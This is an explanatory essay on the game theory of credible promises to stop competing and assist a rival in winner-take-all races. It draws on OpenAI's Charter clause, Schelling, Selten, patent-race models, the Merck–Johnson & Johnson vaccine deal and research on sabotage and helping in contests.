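# Credible commitments to stop competing and assist a rival in winner-take-all races

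## What is the promise, and why might it not be kept?

In a winner-take-all race, such as firms competing for the same patent, the first competitor to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. A competitor can promise in advance that, if a rival comes close to winning, it will stop competing and help that rival. The clearest example is in the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which it defined as largely self-directed systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. If a safety-minded project with the right values came close to building one first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." The company feared that the final stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a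 newer statement of the company's aims, does not contain the promise.

Any competitor in a race of this kind could make such a promise and would face the same difficulty. Making the promise requires no sacrifice at first, because nobody is close to winning and nobody knows who will be. The promise must be kept when a rival is about to win. By then the competitor that made it (the promiser) is behind and has probably spent heavily. It may still have a fair chance of overtaking the rival in front (the leader), and it would have to give up that chance to keep the promise.

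A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, or will have no way to break it. Even a sincere promise can fail this test.

### The trigger, the stopping and the helping

The promise has three parts, and a promiser can fall short on each. The first is the trigger, the condition that obliges the promiser to act. OpenAI suggested a typical trigger, that the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, and left the specifics to be agreed with each rival case by case. Someone therefore has to estimate a probability that nobody can look up. That person may well be the promiser, who would prefer to find that the condition has not yet been met.

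A promiser that stops competing gives up its own chance of winning. Outsiders can often see whether it has stopped, at least where the work needs large teams and expensive equipment. Help is harder to verify because it comes in degrees. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, mentioned a country that agrees to stimulate its exports as much as it can. Exports depend on many things besides the country's efforts, so nobody can reliably measure afterwards whether it did its part. Help for a rival has the same problem, since a promiser that hands over its second-best engineers and last year's results can still say that it has helped.

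### Working backwards from the end

Game theorists treat a situation like this as a game played in stages. *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten, 1994) formally sets out the standard version, in which players choose at each stage knowing everything that anyone did in earlier stages. A strategy in such a game is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play may never reach.

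Backward induction is the usual way to solve a game of this kind when the players move one at a time. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) explain in *Game Theory* that the analyst first finds the best choice at each of the last moves for the player who makes it. The analyst then takes those choices as given, does the same for the moves before them, and continues back to the start of the game.

Schelling's essay describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner, provided that the prisoner does not inform on him. The prisoner would gladly agree, but once free he would have every reason to go to the police and nothing to gain from silence. The kidnapper can foresee this, so he does not release him. Both would prefer release and silence to this outcome, and both may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence without finding one. The prisoner's sincerity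 while captive does not help much, because the kidnapper has to worry about what the prisoner will want after his release.

The general test behind the procedure of backward induction comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced it in 1965 to fix a weakness in an older test, the Nash equilibrium. Named after the mathematician John Nash, this is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. The weakness is that a threat can pass Nash's test even if the threatener would be unlikely to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined threatening to blow up both himself and his listener unless the listener closes the window. If the listener takes the plan as given, closing the window is the best reply, and the threatener then never has to act. But if the listener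 left the window open, the threatener would hardly choose to die rather than put up with a draught.

Selten fixed this by applying the equilibrium test from every point the game could reach. A subgame is everything that can still happen from such a point onwards, treated as a separate game. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, so that no player gains by departing from the plan at any point, whether or not play reaches it. Selten first called these equilibria "perfect", but renamed them in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, to keep the shorter word for a stricter test. The bomb threat fails the subgame test because, once the window is open, the threatener would do better to put up with the cold. As Karl-Göran Mäler said in the *Award ceremony speech* for the economics prize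 that Selten shared in 1994, threats and promises are often empty because the player has no interest in carrying them out when the time comes.

Unlike a successful threat, a successful promise has to be carried out, even though doing so hurts the promiser. The promise to stop and help can therefore fail even Nash's test, which is less strict than Selten's. It fails if there is any real chance that the trigger will come and the promiser would then do better by competing. Selten's test matters more for whatever is supposed to enforce the promise. For example, the other competitors might announce that they will punish anyone who breaks it. If punishing would hurt them as well, their announcement is also a threat, and it needs checking in the same way as the bomb.

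Real people do not always reason like this, as Selten himself pointed out. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If the two play it a known number of times, backward induction rules out cooperation. Both cheat in the last round because there is no future to protect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet in experiments that Selten published with Rolf Stoecker in 1986, experienced subjects cooperated until shortly before the end, so backward induction is a poor forecast of what people will do in the middle of a long relationship. Selten also listed experiments on markets with few sellers, repeated in a similar way, in which cooperation did not appear. Even the prisoner's dilemma results give little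 reason to trust the promise to stop and help, because it falls due near the end, when cooperation in those experiments broke down.

### Threats, promises and commitments

Schelling distinguished a commitment from a promise, though the two are much the same in ordinary speech and OpenAI's phrase "we commit" doesn't separate them. For him, a commitment is a voluntary and irreversible surrender of freedom of choice. People commit themselves by leaving only one course open, or by making every other course too harmful to themselves to take. This requires changing something in the world, not just saying "I am committed", and much of Schelling's essay is about the tricks people use to do it.

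An ordinary commitment fixes what its maker will do, while a threat fixes how its maker will respond to someone else's action, and the response is one the maker would rather not carry out. Schelling suggested calling it a "warning" when the speaker would want to carry it out anyway. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them even if he had said nothing. He is truthfully describing his incentives without committing himself to anything.

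Schelling had more difficulty defining the promise. In the essay, it is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever the agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. In the book, he remarked that the exact definition is not obvious and tried out a stricter one, in which a promise is a commitment that the second party can enforce or release as it chooses. He ended by treating threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, binding oneself selectively and conditionally. His best illustration is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because it would have no way to make its promises credible.

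OpenAI's sentence doesn't fit these definitions neatly. It is conditional, like a threat, but describes a reaction that the other side would welcome. On the stricter definition it is barely a promise, since the Charter names no rival who could hold the company to it or release the company from it. The distinction between a warning and a threat also applies to promises. If a promiser would want to stop anyway once it had fallen far enough behind, its promise is information about its future incentives, which may be useful. If it would want to go on, the promise needs something besides words to make it credible.

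Schelling argued that a promise made without getting anything in return can still benefit whoever makes it, if it leads the other player to choose something that suits both. His example is also about a race, but in it the leader makes the promise. A nation about to acquire a surprise weapon that its enemy could not counter may have reason to renounce it, because otherwise the enemy may attack in desperation while it still can. Schelling added that there must be some way to renounce it. The nation would benefit from being believed, but its enemy has no particular reason to believe it.

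### The best plan today and the best plan tomorrow

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can break a promise without being weak or acting in bad faith. Their example is a river valley that floods. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will never build dams and levees to protect the valley. But once enough people live there, protecting their houses becomes the government's best choice, even though dams and levees are expensive. People thinking of moving to the valley can foresee this, so they build their houses, and the government then builds the levees.

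This is time inconsistency: a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. People decide where to live by guessing what the government will do later. By the time it acts, they have already decided, so nothing makes it weigh how their predictions of its choice affected those decisions. This happens even though the government in the example has kept the same aims and learned nothing new. Kydland and Prescott insisted that it is not short-sighted either, since at every date it considers the whole future and picks the best available course.

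The race has the same structure. If the leader trusts the promise, it can take its time over the last and most dangerous stretch, which is what OpenAI said it wanted. It can't do that if it expects the promiser to keep racing. But by the time the promiser has to decide whether to stop, how careful the leader has been up to that point is already settled, so the promiser has only the rest of the race to consider.

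### An example in numbers

In an invented example with made-up numbers, two equally good competitors race for a prize worth 100. At some point one pulls ahead, and each is equally likely to be the leader. If the trailing competitor keeps competing, it wins with probability *q* = 0.3 and the leader wins with probability *p* = 0.5. If it stops and helps, the leader's chance rises to *p′* = 0.9. In all remaining cases, nobody wins and both get 0.

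| Once one competitor is ahead | Leader's chance | Promiser's chance | Nobody wins | Leader expects | Promiser expects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promiser keeps competing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Promiser stops and helps | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

Before the race starts, neither competitor knows whether it will lead or trail. Without the promise, each has an even chance of leading, with an expected payoff of 50, or trailing, with an expected payoff of 30, for an average of 40. If both make the promise and keep it, each has an even chance of an expected payoff of 90 or 0, for an average of 45, so both would make it. Even a very cautious competitor would, because everyone finishes with either 100 or nothing, and the promise raises each one's chance of getting the 100 from 40 to 45 per cent. The gain exists because help makes it more likely that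 somebody wins. In general, two evenly matched competitors who care only about the prize will both want the promise beforehand whenever *p′* is greater than *p* + *q*.

The 45 does not subtract the effort each competitor puts into getting ahead. Without the promise, being in front is worth 20 more than being behind (50 against 30), but with it the gap is 90. Competitors who believed the promise would therefore have reason to fight much harder for the early lead, and if each put an extra 5 into doing so, the promise's whole advantage would be gone.

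Suppose that one of them falls behind. It has no stake in the leader's success, meaning that the leader's victory is worth nothing to it, and no share, meaning that the leader will hand over none of the prize. Keeping the promise yields 0 and breaking it yields 30, so the promiser breaks it, as it would for any *q* above zero. The leader would gain 40 from the promiser's help, more than the 30 that the promiser would lose, but none of the 40 goes to the promiser. Even if the promiser does stop, it gets 0 whether it helps or not, so it will prefer not to help if helping has any downside, such as lost staff time or secrets given away.

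By backward induction, both competitors can see at the start that whoever falls behind will keep competing, so each expects 40. Exchanging promises is free and doesn't change this expectation, even though both know that 45 was available.

The promise will be kept only if something changes the 30 that the promiser expects from breaking it or the 0 it expects from keeping it, or takes the choice away. The 30 shrinks if the promiser is so far behind that it has little left to lose. At *q* = 0.01, breaking the promise is worth only 1. The 30 also shrinks if continuing to race makes a disaster that would harm every competitor more likely. The 0 grows if the promiser has a stake in the leader's victory, perhaps because the two want similar things done with the prize. It also grows if the leader will hand over a share after winning, but the leader would have to keep that promise when it no longer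 needs help. Concern for its reputation may also deter the promiser from breaking its word, if it expects later dealings that matter enough compared with the prize. Finally, the promiser can use a commitment device, which is anything done in advance that removes the option of breaking the promise or makes breaking it worse for the promiser, such as a contract with a heavy penalty. In the example, the competitors should set one up before anyone is ahead, while both expect to gain 5 from it. A competitor that already knows it is behind has 30 to lose and will not sign without getting something in return.

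## When does a trailing competitor stop of its own accord?

A promise to stop makes a difference only if the competitor would otherwise have gone on. In the example above, it would always have gone on, because continuing cost it nothing. Real competitors pay for staff, equipment and buildings for as long as they stay in a race, and some leave without having promised anything. Economists have studied their reasons for leaving mostly in patent races.

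### When past work doesn't count

In the simplest models, each firm has a constant hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), sets out the two standard versions. Firms pay a running cost until one of them wins in Lee and Wilde (1980), whereas they pay everything at the start in Loury (1979).

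Take the running cost first. The trailing firm has a hazard rate of *m* and its rival has *h*. The prize is worth *V*, and staying in the race costs *c* a year. At any moment the firm expects to gain *mV* a year and spend *c*, so it is ahead by *mV* − *c* for as long as the race lasts. The chance that the race is still on shrinks at the rate *h* + *m*, because either firm may end it, and the firm also discounts later money at a rate *r*. Adding up *mV* − *c* over the whole future, shrinking at the combined rate, gives the value of continuing:

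(*mV* − *c*) / (*r* + *h* + *m*)

The rival's hazard rate appears only in the denominator, which is always positive, so a faster rival makes continuing less valuable but can never make it a loss. Suppose that the prize is 100, the firm's hazard rate is 0.1 a year, its running cost is 6 a year and there is no discounting. Against an equally fast rival, the firm has an even chance of winning, and continuing is worth 20. If the rival's hazard rate is 9.9, the firm has a 1 per cent chance and continuing is worth 0.4, still more than zero. In each month of the race, the firm pays the same running cost for the same small chance of winning, and a faster rival only reduces the expected number of months.

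Without discounting, the formula can be rearranged as *q*(*V* − *c*/*m*), where *q* is the firm's chance of winning and *c*/*m* is the total it would expect to spend if it had no rivals. So in this model a firm quits only if it would also have quit with no rivals, and learning that a rival will probably win soon gives it no reason to stop.

Vickers shows that in Lee and Wilde's version, each firm works harder when it has more rivals. Winning brings the prize but also ends the race, so a firm that wins now gains the prize minus the value of its place in the race. Extra rivals lower that value, which makes winning now more attractive.

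The rival's speed matters if a firm has to pay a lump sum *F* to take part and nothing afterwards. The firm then enters only if *mV* / (*r* + *h* + *m*) is greater than *F*. With the same prize and hazard rate as before, this expression is 50 against a rival with a hazard rate of 0.1 and 10 against one with a rate of 0.9. A firm facing a lump sum of 20 would therefore enter against the slow rival and stay out against the fast one.

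Once the firm has paid, though, it can't recover the money by leaving. A trailing competitor is therefore most likely to stop just before its next big expense, such as a new factory or a final round of trials, and least likely to stop just after it.

### When a lead counts

As Vickers points out, these models do not really describe races, because nobody can be ahead. A firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that has just started. If progress accumulates, falling behind can be enough to make a competitor leave.

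*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. Two firms work at the same fixed pace, but one started slightly earlier. The prize would cover the expected costs of one firm, but not of two that both raced to the end. The later starter then drops out at once, however small the head start.

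The argument uses backward induction. If both kept going, the earlier starter would be the first to reach the point where finishing was worthwhile even against a rival, and it would never quit after that. The later starter, not yet at that point, would then face a loss and have to quit. Both can foresee this, so the later starter quits now to save its money, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

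Whether a trailing competitor stops depends on the size of the prize. If both firms could expect to profit from racing to the end, both would stay in, regardless of who was ahead. Other things equal, a small lead is least likely to make the trailing firm stop when the prize is enormous.

Whether a follower drops out also depends on whether it can overtake the leader. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a lucky follower could finish the first stage before the leader, which might make the leader drop out instead. They call this leapfrogging. When it is possible, a follower may stay in the race for a while or until the end.

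Secrecy can have the same effect as luck. In another of their models, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps and learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period, it can do nothing, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance.

In an invented example, the prize is 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the leader has one step left.

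- If its rival also has one step left, both take two steps, since a firm that took only one would lose. Each pays 20 for an even chance of 100 and so expects 30.
- If the rival has three steps left, it drops out. The leader will finish this period, and the rival can't.
- If the rival has two steps left, it can force a tie, but only by taking two steps while the leader takes one. Neither can afford to be predictable. A leader that was sure to take one step would invite the rival to take two, while a leader that was sure to take two would be wasting money on a rival that had already left. In equilibrium the leader takes the single step 40 per cent of the time, and the follower drops out 70 per cent of the time. The leader expects 80 and the follower expects 0.

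A follower one step behind therefore loses nothing by keeping a promise to stop, as long as the leader doesn't believe it. A leader that believed the promise would gain from it, because it would always take the cheap step and expect 95 instead of 80. But the follower could then take two steps, force a tie and expect 30, which it would give up by keeping the promise.

Which competitor gives up depends on more than who has the technical lead. Vickers and Christopher Harris modeled a race in which two competitors take turns choosing how far to advance, with no luck involved. One of them usually gives up immediately, and the other proceeds at the pace it would choose if it were alone. If they start close together, whoever moves first jumps far enough ahead to discourage the other. A competitor that is farther from the finish can still drive its rival out if it wants the prize more, is more patient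 or can advance at lower cost.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Vickers thought the lack of uncertainty was the least satisfactory feature of that model. In models with uncertainty, followers mostly slow down. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. Economists call the follower's loss of effort the discouragement effect.

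In an example from Vickers's thesis, two firms each have to complete three stages, and each chooses its effort based on both firms' positions. A firm's hazard rate for completing its current stage equals its effort, and its costs rise with the square of effort. The efforts below are Vickers's, for a prize of 1, and the chances and values follow from them.

| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Follower's chance of winning | Value of continuing to the follower, as a share of the prize |
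|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 23% | 7% |

Continuing is worth less to the follower than its chance of winning suggests, because it still has to pay for the rest of the race. A follower one stage behind a leader on the last stage has a 20 per cent chance of winning but expects to spend about 12 per cent of the prize, so continuing is worth about 8 per cent of the prize.

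No competitor in this example ever quits entirely, because the cost assumption makes a very small effort almost free. A laboratory with rent and salaries to pay can't run at a tenth of its normal pace for a hundredth of the money, and it would probably close once continuing was worth only 1 per cent of the prize.

The leader also slows down as its rival drops back, with its effort on the last stage falling from 0.67 to 0.38 and then to 0.17. A leader with a distant rival therefore already has much of the freedom to slow down that the promise is supposed to provide.

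How strongly a lead discourages the follower depends partly on whether the follower can learn from the leader. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, modelled a contest in which extra effort by the side that is investing more can make the other side's effort either less or more effective. They expect it to be less effective where patents are strong, and more effective where the trailing firm can imitate results or hire people who know them. Their model covers a one-off contest, not a race over time, but a follower that can learn from the leader would presumably also have more reason to stay in a race.

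A competitor's visible effort does not drive out all its rivals. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) studied contests in which identical players choose their efforts in turn, and later players can see what earlier ones have done. The early players work harder to discourage the later ones. The later players cut back, but by less than the early players have added, so total effort rises.

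### Waiting for the other to quit

Sometimes neither competitor can win while the other remains. For example, two firms might fight over a market big enough for only one, with both losing money until one leaves. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and Hinnosaar groups it with auctions in which the losers also pay.

Suppose that each firm loses *c* a year while both remain, and that the survivor gets *V*. In one equilibrium, each firm leaves at random, at a rate of *c*/*V* a year. The expected gain from staying a little longer then equals the loss from doing so, so neither firm has a reason to change its plan. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 5, each firm leaves at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The contest lasts ten years on average, and the firms' expected combined loss is 100, equal to the entire prize.

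There are also equilibria in which one firm leaves immediately because the other would never leave. These are subgame-perfect because neither firm can gain by deviating at any point. A promise to stop can be self-enforcing here. If the rival believes the promise, it stays, and the promiser does best to leave when the rival is certain to stay.

In the race with steps, belief had the opposite effect, because a leader that relaxed could be overtaken. A firm in a war of attrition can't overtake its rival, so it can win only by outlasting it. Many contests combine features of both. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, for example, two firms can't both profit by staying in, and the head start determines which one leaves.

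### Do people who fall behind give up?

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) experimentally tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race. In a version that Vickers solved in his thesis, the winner is the first to get a set number of stages ahead. For this version, the theory predicts that the leader works twice as hard as the follower when one stage ahead and four times as hard when two ahead.

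Zizzo's subjects mostly did not behave as the theory predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly for the leader. Subjects who were level did invest more near the end, as predicted, but this may be because investment generally rose with progress, for reasons the theory doesn't explain. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

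This is one experiment, and firms, unlike experimental subjects, are constrained by creditors and budgets. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a firm that has promised to stop will lose the will to compete when the models predict. If people who are moderately behind keep trying about as hard as the leader, a promise to stop is harder to keep than the models suggest.

### Merck and Johnson & Johnson

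In early 2021 the American drug company Merck stopped competing and then agreed to help a rival, but as a business decision rather than to honour an earlier promise to do so. Merck (2021) announced on 25 January that it was ending work on both of its COVID-19 vaccine candidates. In the first phase of human trials, they had produced weaker immune responses than natural infection does and than had been reported for other vaccines. Merck planned to concentrate on two treatments for the disease instead.

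Five weeks later, on 2 March, Merck (2021) announced that it would help to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which American regulators had cleared in February. Merck would produce the active substance and fill the vials, which *BARDA helps facilitate historic Merck-J&J COVID-19 vaccine collaboration* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, 2021) describes as two of Johnson & Johnson's biggest bottlenecks. BARDA, a US agency that funds medical countermeasures, would give Merck up to $268.8 million to adapt its plants for COVID-19 vaccines and medicines. *Biden set to announce vaccine manufacturing partnership between Merck and Johnson & Johnson* (Marquardt, 2021) reported that officials expected the deal to increase supply quickly.

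Fox Business' *J&J slashes production of its unpopular COVID-19 shot* reports that Merck's plant in Pennsylvania, which filled vials of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, released its first doses only in late 2021, mainly for use abroad. Merck's plant in Durham, North Carolina, was supposed to do the harder job of making the active substance, but had produced no commercial doses. One person familiar with the matter blamed technical problems and the late arrival of ingredients and components. Meanwhile, demand for the vaccine had slumped. In October 2022 Johnson & Johnson took Merck to arbitration over the partnership, and Merck made counterclaims. Neither company disclosed what the dispute was about.

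Merck gave up little by stopping, because the trial results had already taken away most of its chance. It helped Johnson & Johnson only afterwards, under contract, with public money and at the government's urging. The race was also not winner-take-all, since several vaccines reached the market. People in the United States received about 19 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and roughly 400 million of Pfizer and BioNTech's original one. Merck's decision is therefore poor evidence that a company would step aside while it could still win. The company's small output is more informative, because it suggests that even a willing, paid helper may deliver much less than expected.

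### How far behind is far enough?

A competitor in Merck's position would stop without having promised to, because it can no longer win. In Vickers's example, a firm with three stages left when the leader has one is nearly in that position. It would lose about 1 per cent of the prize by stopping, and the leader has already slowed down.

A promiser gives up the most when the competitors are nearly level. On the last stage of the same example, each firm's place in the race is worth a third of the prize after costs, and both are working their hardest. A promise can easily take effect at this point if its trigger depends only on the leader. OpenAI's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.35 a year. A promiser with the same hazard rate would have an even chance of finishing first but would still have to stop.

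The intermediate case is a firm one stage behind a leader that is on its last stage. Without a promise to stop, the firm would continue, for a 20 per cent chance of winning that is worth 8 per cent of the prize. The leader would also work more than twice as hard as it would against a rival two stages behind. A promise to stop would therefore make a real difference, and a modest payment or a stake in the leader's success might be worth more to the firm than the 8 per cent it would give up. However, Zizzo's subjects who were moderately behind did not invest as if their chances had shrunk so far, which is a reason not to rely on that figure.

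## When is it worth helping a rival to win?

A competitor that drops out has no obvious reason to help whoever is left. Merck's decision to stop did not in itself help Johnson & Johnson, which got help only once there was a contract and public money. For a competitor that has promised both to stop and to help, what matters is whether doing both is worth more to it than continuing to race.

### What the promiser needs

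Take the prize as 1. If the promiser keeps competing, it wins with probability *q*. The leader wins with probability *p*, and its victory is worth *a* to the promiser (the stake), so the promiser expects *q* + *ap* in total. If the promiser stops and helps, the leader wins with probability *p′* and then hands over a share *s*, so the promiser expects (*a* + *s*)*p′*. Leaving aside any costs it saves by stopping, the promiser will stop and help only if

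(*a* + *s*)*p′* ≥ *q* + *ap*

In the running example, *q* is 0.3, *p* is 0.5 and *p′* is 0.9. Without a share, the promiser would give up 30 percentage points of its own chance of winning to add 40 to the leader's. That is worthwhile only if the promiser's stake is at least 0.75, meaning the leader's victory is worth at least three quarters as much to it as its own. Two charities looking for the same cure might value each other's success that highly, but two firms after the same patent probably wouldn't.

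A share of the prize can make up for a smaller stake. The promiser needs 20 per cent of the prize if its stake is 0.3, and a third if it has no stake. That third is much less than the stake of three quarters it would need without a share, because it gets the share only if it stops but benefits from its stake whenever the leader wins, even if it has raced to the end.

Suppose instead that the promiser stopped without helping, and that this raised the leader's chance only to 0.7. Without a share, the promiser would give up 30 percentage points of its own chance to add 20 to the leader's, and would do so only if it valued the leader's victory at least one and a half times as much as its own. So a promiser that cares about the leader's success may find it worthwhile to stop and help, but not just to stop.

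A promiser that has stopped competing must still decide whether to help. Its help adds the last 20 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, which are worth 6 per cent of the prize to a promiser with a stake of 0.3, or 10 per cent if it is also due a 20 per cent share. If the promiser would lose more than that in staff time and secrets, it will not help.

The promiser needs a smaller share of the prize if stopping saves it the cost of racing. If racing on would have cost it 12 per cent of the prize, a promiser with no stake needs a share of only 20 per cent instead of a third. It would also need less if continued racing made a danger worse.

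### What the leader can offer

A leader that cares only about its own share of the prize expects *p* if the promiser keeps racing and (1 − *s*)*p′* if the promiser helps. It is no worse off with the deal as long as (1 − *s*)*p′* is at least *p*. In the example, it can offer a share of up to 44 per cent.

| Promiser's stake in the leader's victory | Smallest share the promiser will accept | Largest share the leader will offer | Is there a bargain? |
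|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 47% | 44% | No |
| 0 | 33% | 44% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 20% | 44% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0% | 44% | Yes |

The stake is negative if the leader's victory would actively hurt the promiser, such as by putting it out of business. In this example, no bargain is possible once that harm exceeds a quarter of the prize.

For a promiser with no stake, the smallest acceptable share is *q*/*p′* and the largest possible offer is 1 − *p*/*p′*, so a bargain is possible only if *p′* is at least *p* + *q*. Two evenly matched competitors would both want the promise before the race under almost the same condition. Help has to make it more likely that somebody wins, because moving the promiser's chances to the leader creates no gain to share.

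That rules out many races. If one of the two is certain to win anyway, their combined chance, *p* + *q*, is already 1, and help cannot raise the leader's chance, *p′*, above it. A promiser with a 30 per cent chance would want 30 per cent of the prize to give it up, and the leader would gain exactly 30 per cent from its withdrawal, so they would have nothing to divide except the costs they saved or the benefit of finishing sooner. A deal is easier to find when both might fail, as in very hard research.

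In the running example, the two expect 80 between them if they race and 90 if they cooperate, so they have 10 to divide. An even split gives the promiser a share of about 39 per cent, so the promiser expects 35 and the leader 55. The gap between leading and trailing is then 20, the same as with no promise, compared with 90 under an unpaid promise.

One drawback of the share is that the promiser's price rises with *q*, so a trailing competitor can ask for more if it looks dangerous. It may keep spending on a project it no longer expects to finish, hoping that the leader will buy it out. All of this also assumes that the leader will pay after it has won, which is far from obvious.

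### Why contestants withhold help

Economists have studied help between rivals mostly inside firms, where colleagues who are supposed to work together also compete for promotion. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when rewards depend on rank, a smaller pay gap can benefit the firm. A worker can rise in the ranking by doing better or by making a colleague do worse, and a wider pay gap strengthens the incentive to do both. Helping a colleague lowers the worker's own chance of winning the higher pay.

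Lazear defined sabotage as any costly action that lowers another worker's output. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of later research, treats it as the opposite of help. The survey describes Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, when the company rated employees against each other and some withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead. An outsider would have had trouble telling whether these employees were withholding information or were just busy.

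*Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1993) tested the idea by surveying 839 employees at 23 Australian workplaces. Drago and Garvey asked employees how often their fellow workers refused to share tools or machines, so nobody had to rate their own generosity. They then estimated how much extra pay a worker in each group could expect from winning promotion.

In the model, a worker in a group with long-serving staff had a 51.5 per cent chance of reporting that colleagues never refused to lend tools. Raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week cut this to 41.6 per cent, or to 47.3 per cent after allowing for how monitoring and the variety of people's work changed the effect. Either drop is modest, given that the prize doubled. The data also cover only one point in time and only the lending of tools, and several of the results weakened after allowing for differences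 between workplaces. But the drop is in the direction Lazear predicted, and bigger prizes also went with less absence from work, as expected if people were working harder for themselves.

Drago and Garvey also found that larger prizes did less damage in groups that met often with their supervisor to discuss targets, which they took as a sign that the firm could see who was helping. Their model predicted that profit-sharing would encourage help, but in the version published five years later (Drago and Garvey 1998), they reported that it seemed to have little effect. This may be because an employee in a large company gets back only a tiny fraction of what a colleague gains from being helped. A promiser with a third of the prize at stake has more to gain from helping, though the individual engineers it sends to the leader may not.

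Experimenters can observe sabotage directly in the laboratory. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, found that people worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the gap between winning and losing was wider. They sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", and also when they talked and agreed to split the prizes more equally.

A winner-take-all race has the widest possible gap between the winner's prize and the loser's, and the leader is the natural target for sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that contestants aim most of their sabotage at the most able player. A promiser that still has some chance of overtaking the leader therefore has reason to give poor help in ways that are hard to detect. Once it has stopped competing and can't easily start again, it gains nothing by slowing the leader down, unless the leader's victory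 would hurt it. So a leader would be wise to check whether the promiser has closed its own project before letting the promiser's engineers in.

### A lot of help or none

Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, asked when an employer should want workers to help each other. In his model, each worker decides how hard to work on his own task and how much to help with other people's, and the employer influences both through pay. It is best for the employer to have workers either do only their own jobs or help each other substantially, and it is never best to have them help only a little.

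In a companion paper, *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, Itoh (1991) points out that a self-interested worker will help a colleague only if his pay depends on how the colleague's task turns out. This exposes him to the colleague's bad luck and weakens the link between each worker's own effort and his pay, which tempts both to slack. But a worker who receives help can put less effort into his task, and the employer may pay less for moderate effort from two people than for exhausting effort from one. Whether encouraging help is worthwhile depends partly on whether the same luck affects both tasks. If it does, the employer does better to base pay on a comparison of the two workers, and then neither wants the other to do well.

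A race usually has no employer to set the pay, so the result doesn't apply directly. But it suggests that paying a rival a small amount for a little help is a poor deal for both sides. A leader might do better to leave a distant rival alone, or to make it a real partner with a large enough share to care about the outcome.

It is hard to decide how large the loser's share should be, because it also affects how people behave before anyone is close to winning. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Wu (2024) modelled a group of equally productive researchers working towards a breakthrough that may be impossible. If losers gain too much from someone else's success, each researcher leaves the work to the others and they give up too early, but if losers suffer from it, they carry on with a hopeless project for fear that someone else will get there first.

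Winner-take-all rewards and equal sharing are both inefficient in Wu's model. The losers should get about as much as their time and equipment would have earned elsewhere, regardless of how much the winner gets. There is no reason to expect this amount to match the 33 to 44 per cent that the two competitors would settle on late in the race. A share large enough to persuade a promiser to stop late in the race may also reduce its effort early on.

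### Joint ventures and licences

Competing firms sometimes agree to share an invention before either has made it. In a research joint venture, they pay for the research together and can both use the result. Carmakers have set up many such ventures to develop electric vehicles, including one between Daimler and Geely for battery-powered Smart cars.

Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, worked out when such a venture makes success more likely. In their model, only one of many possible approaches to an invention will work, and nobody knows which. Two firms working separately will both pay for some of the same approaches. A joint venture pays for each approach only once and can spend the savings on approaches that neither firm would have tried, which matters most when borrowing is expensive. This is one way for *p′* to exceed *p* + *q*. Brunner and colleagues also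 cite evidence that firms short of capital are more likely to join such ventures.

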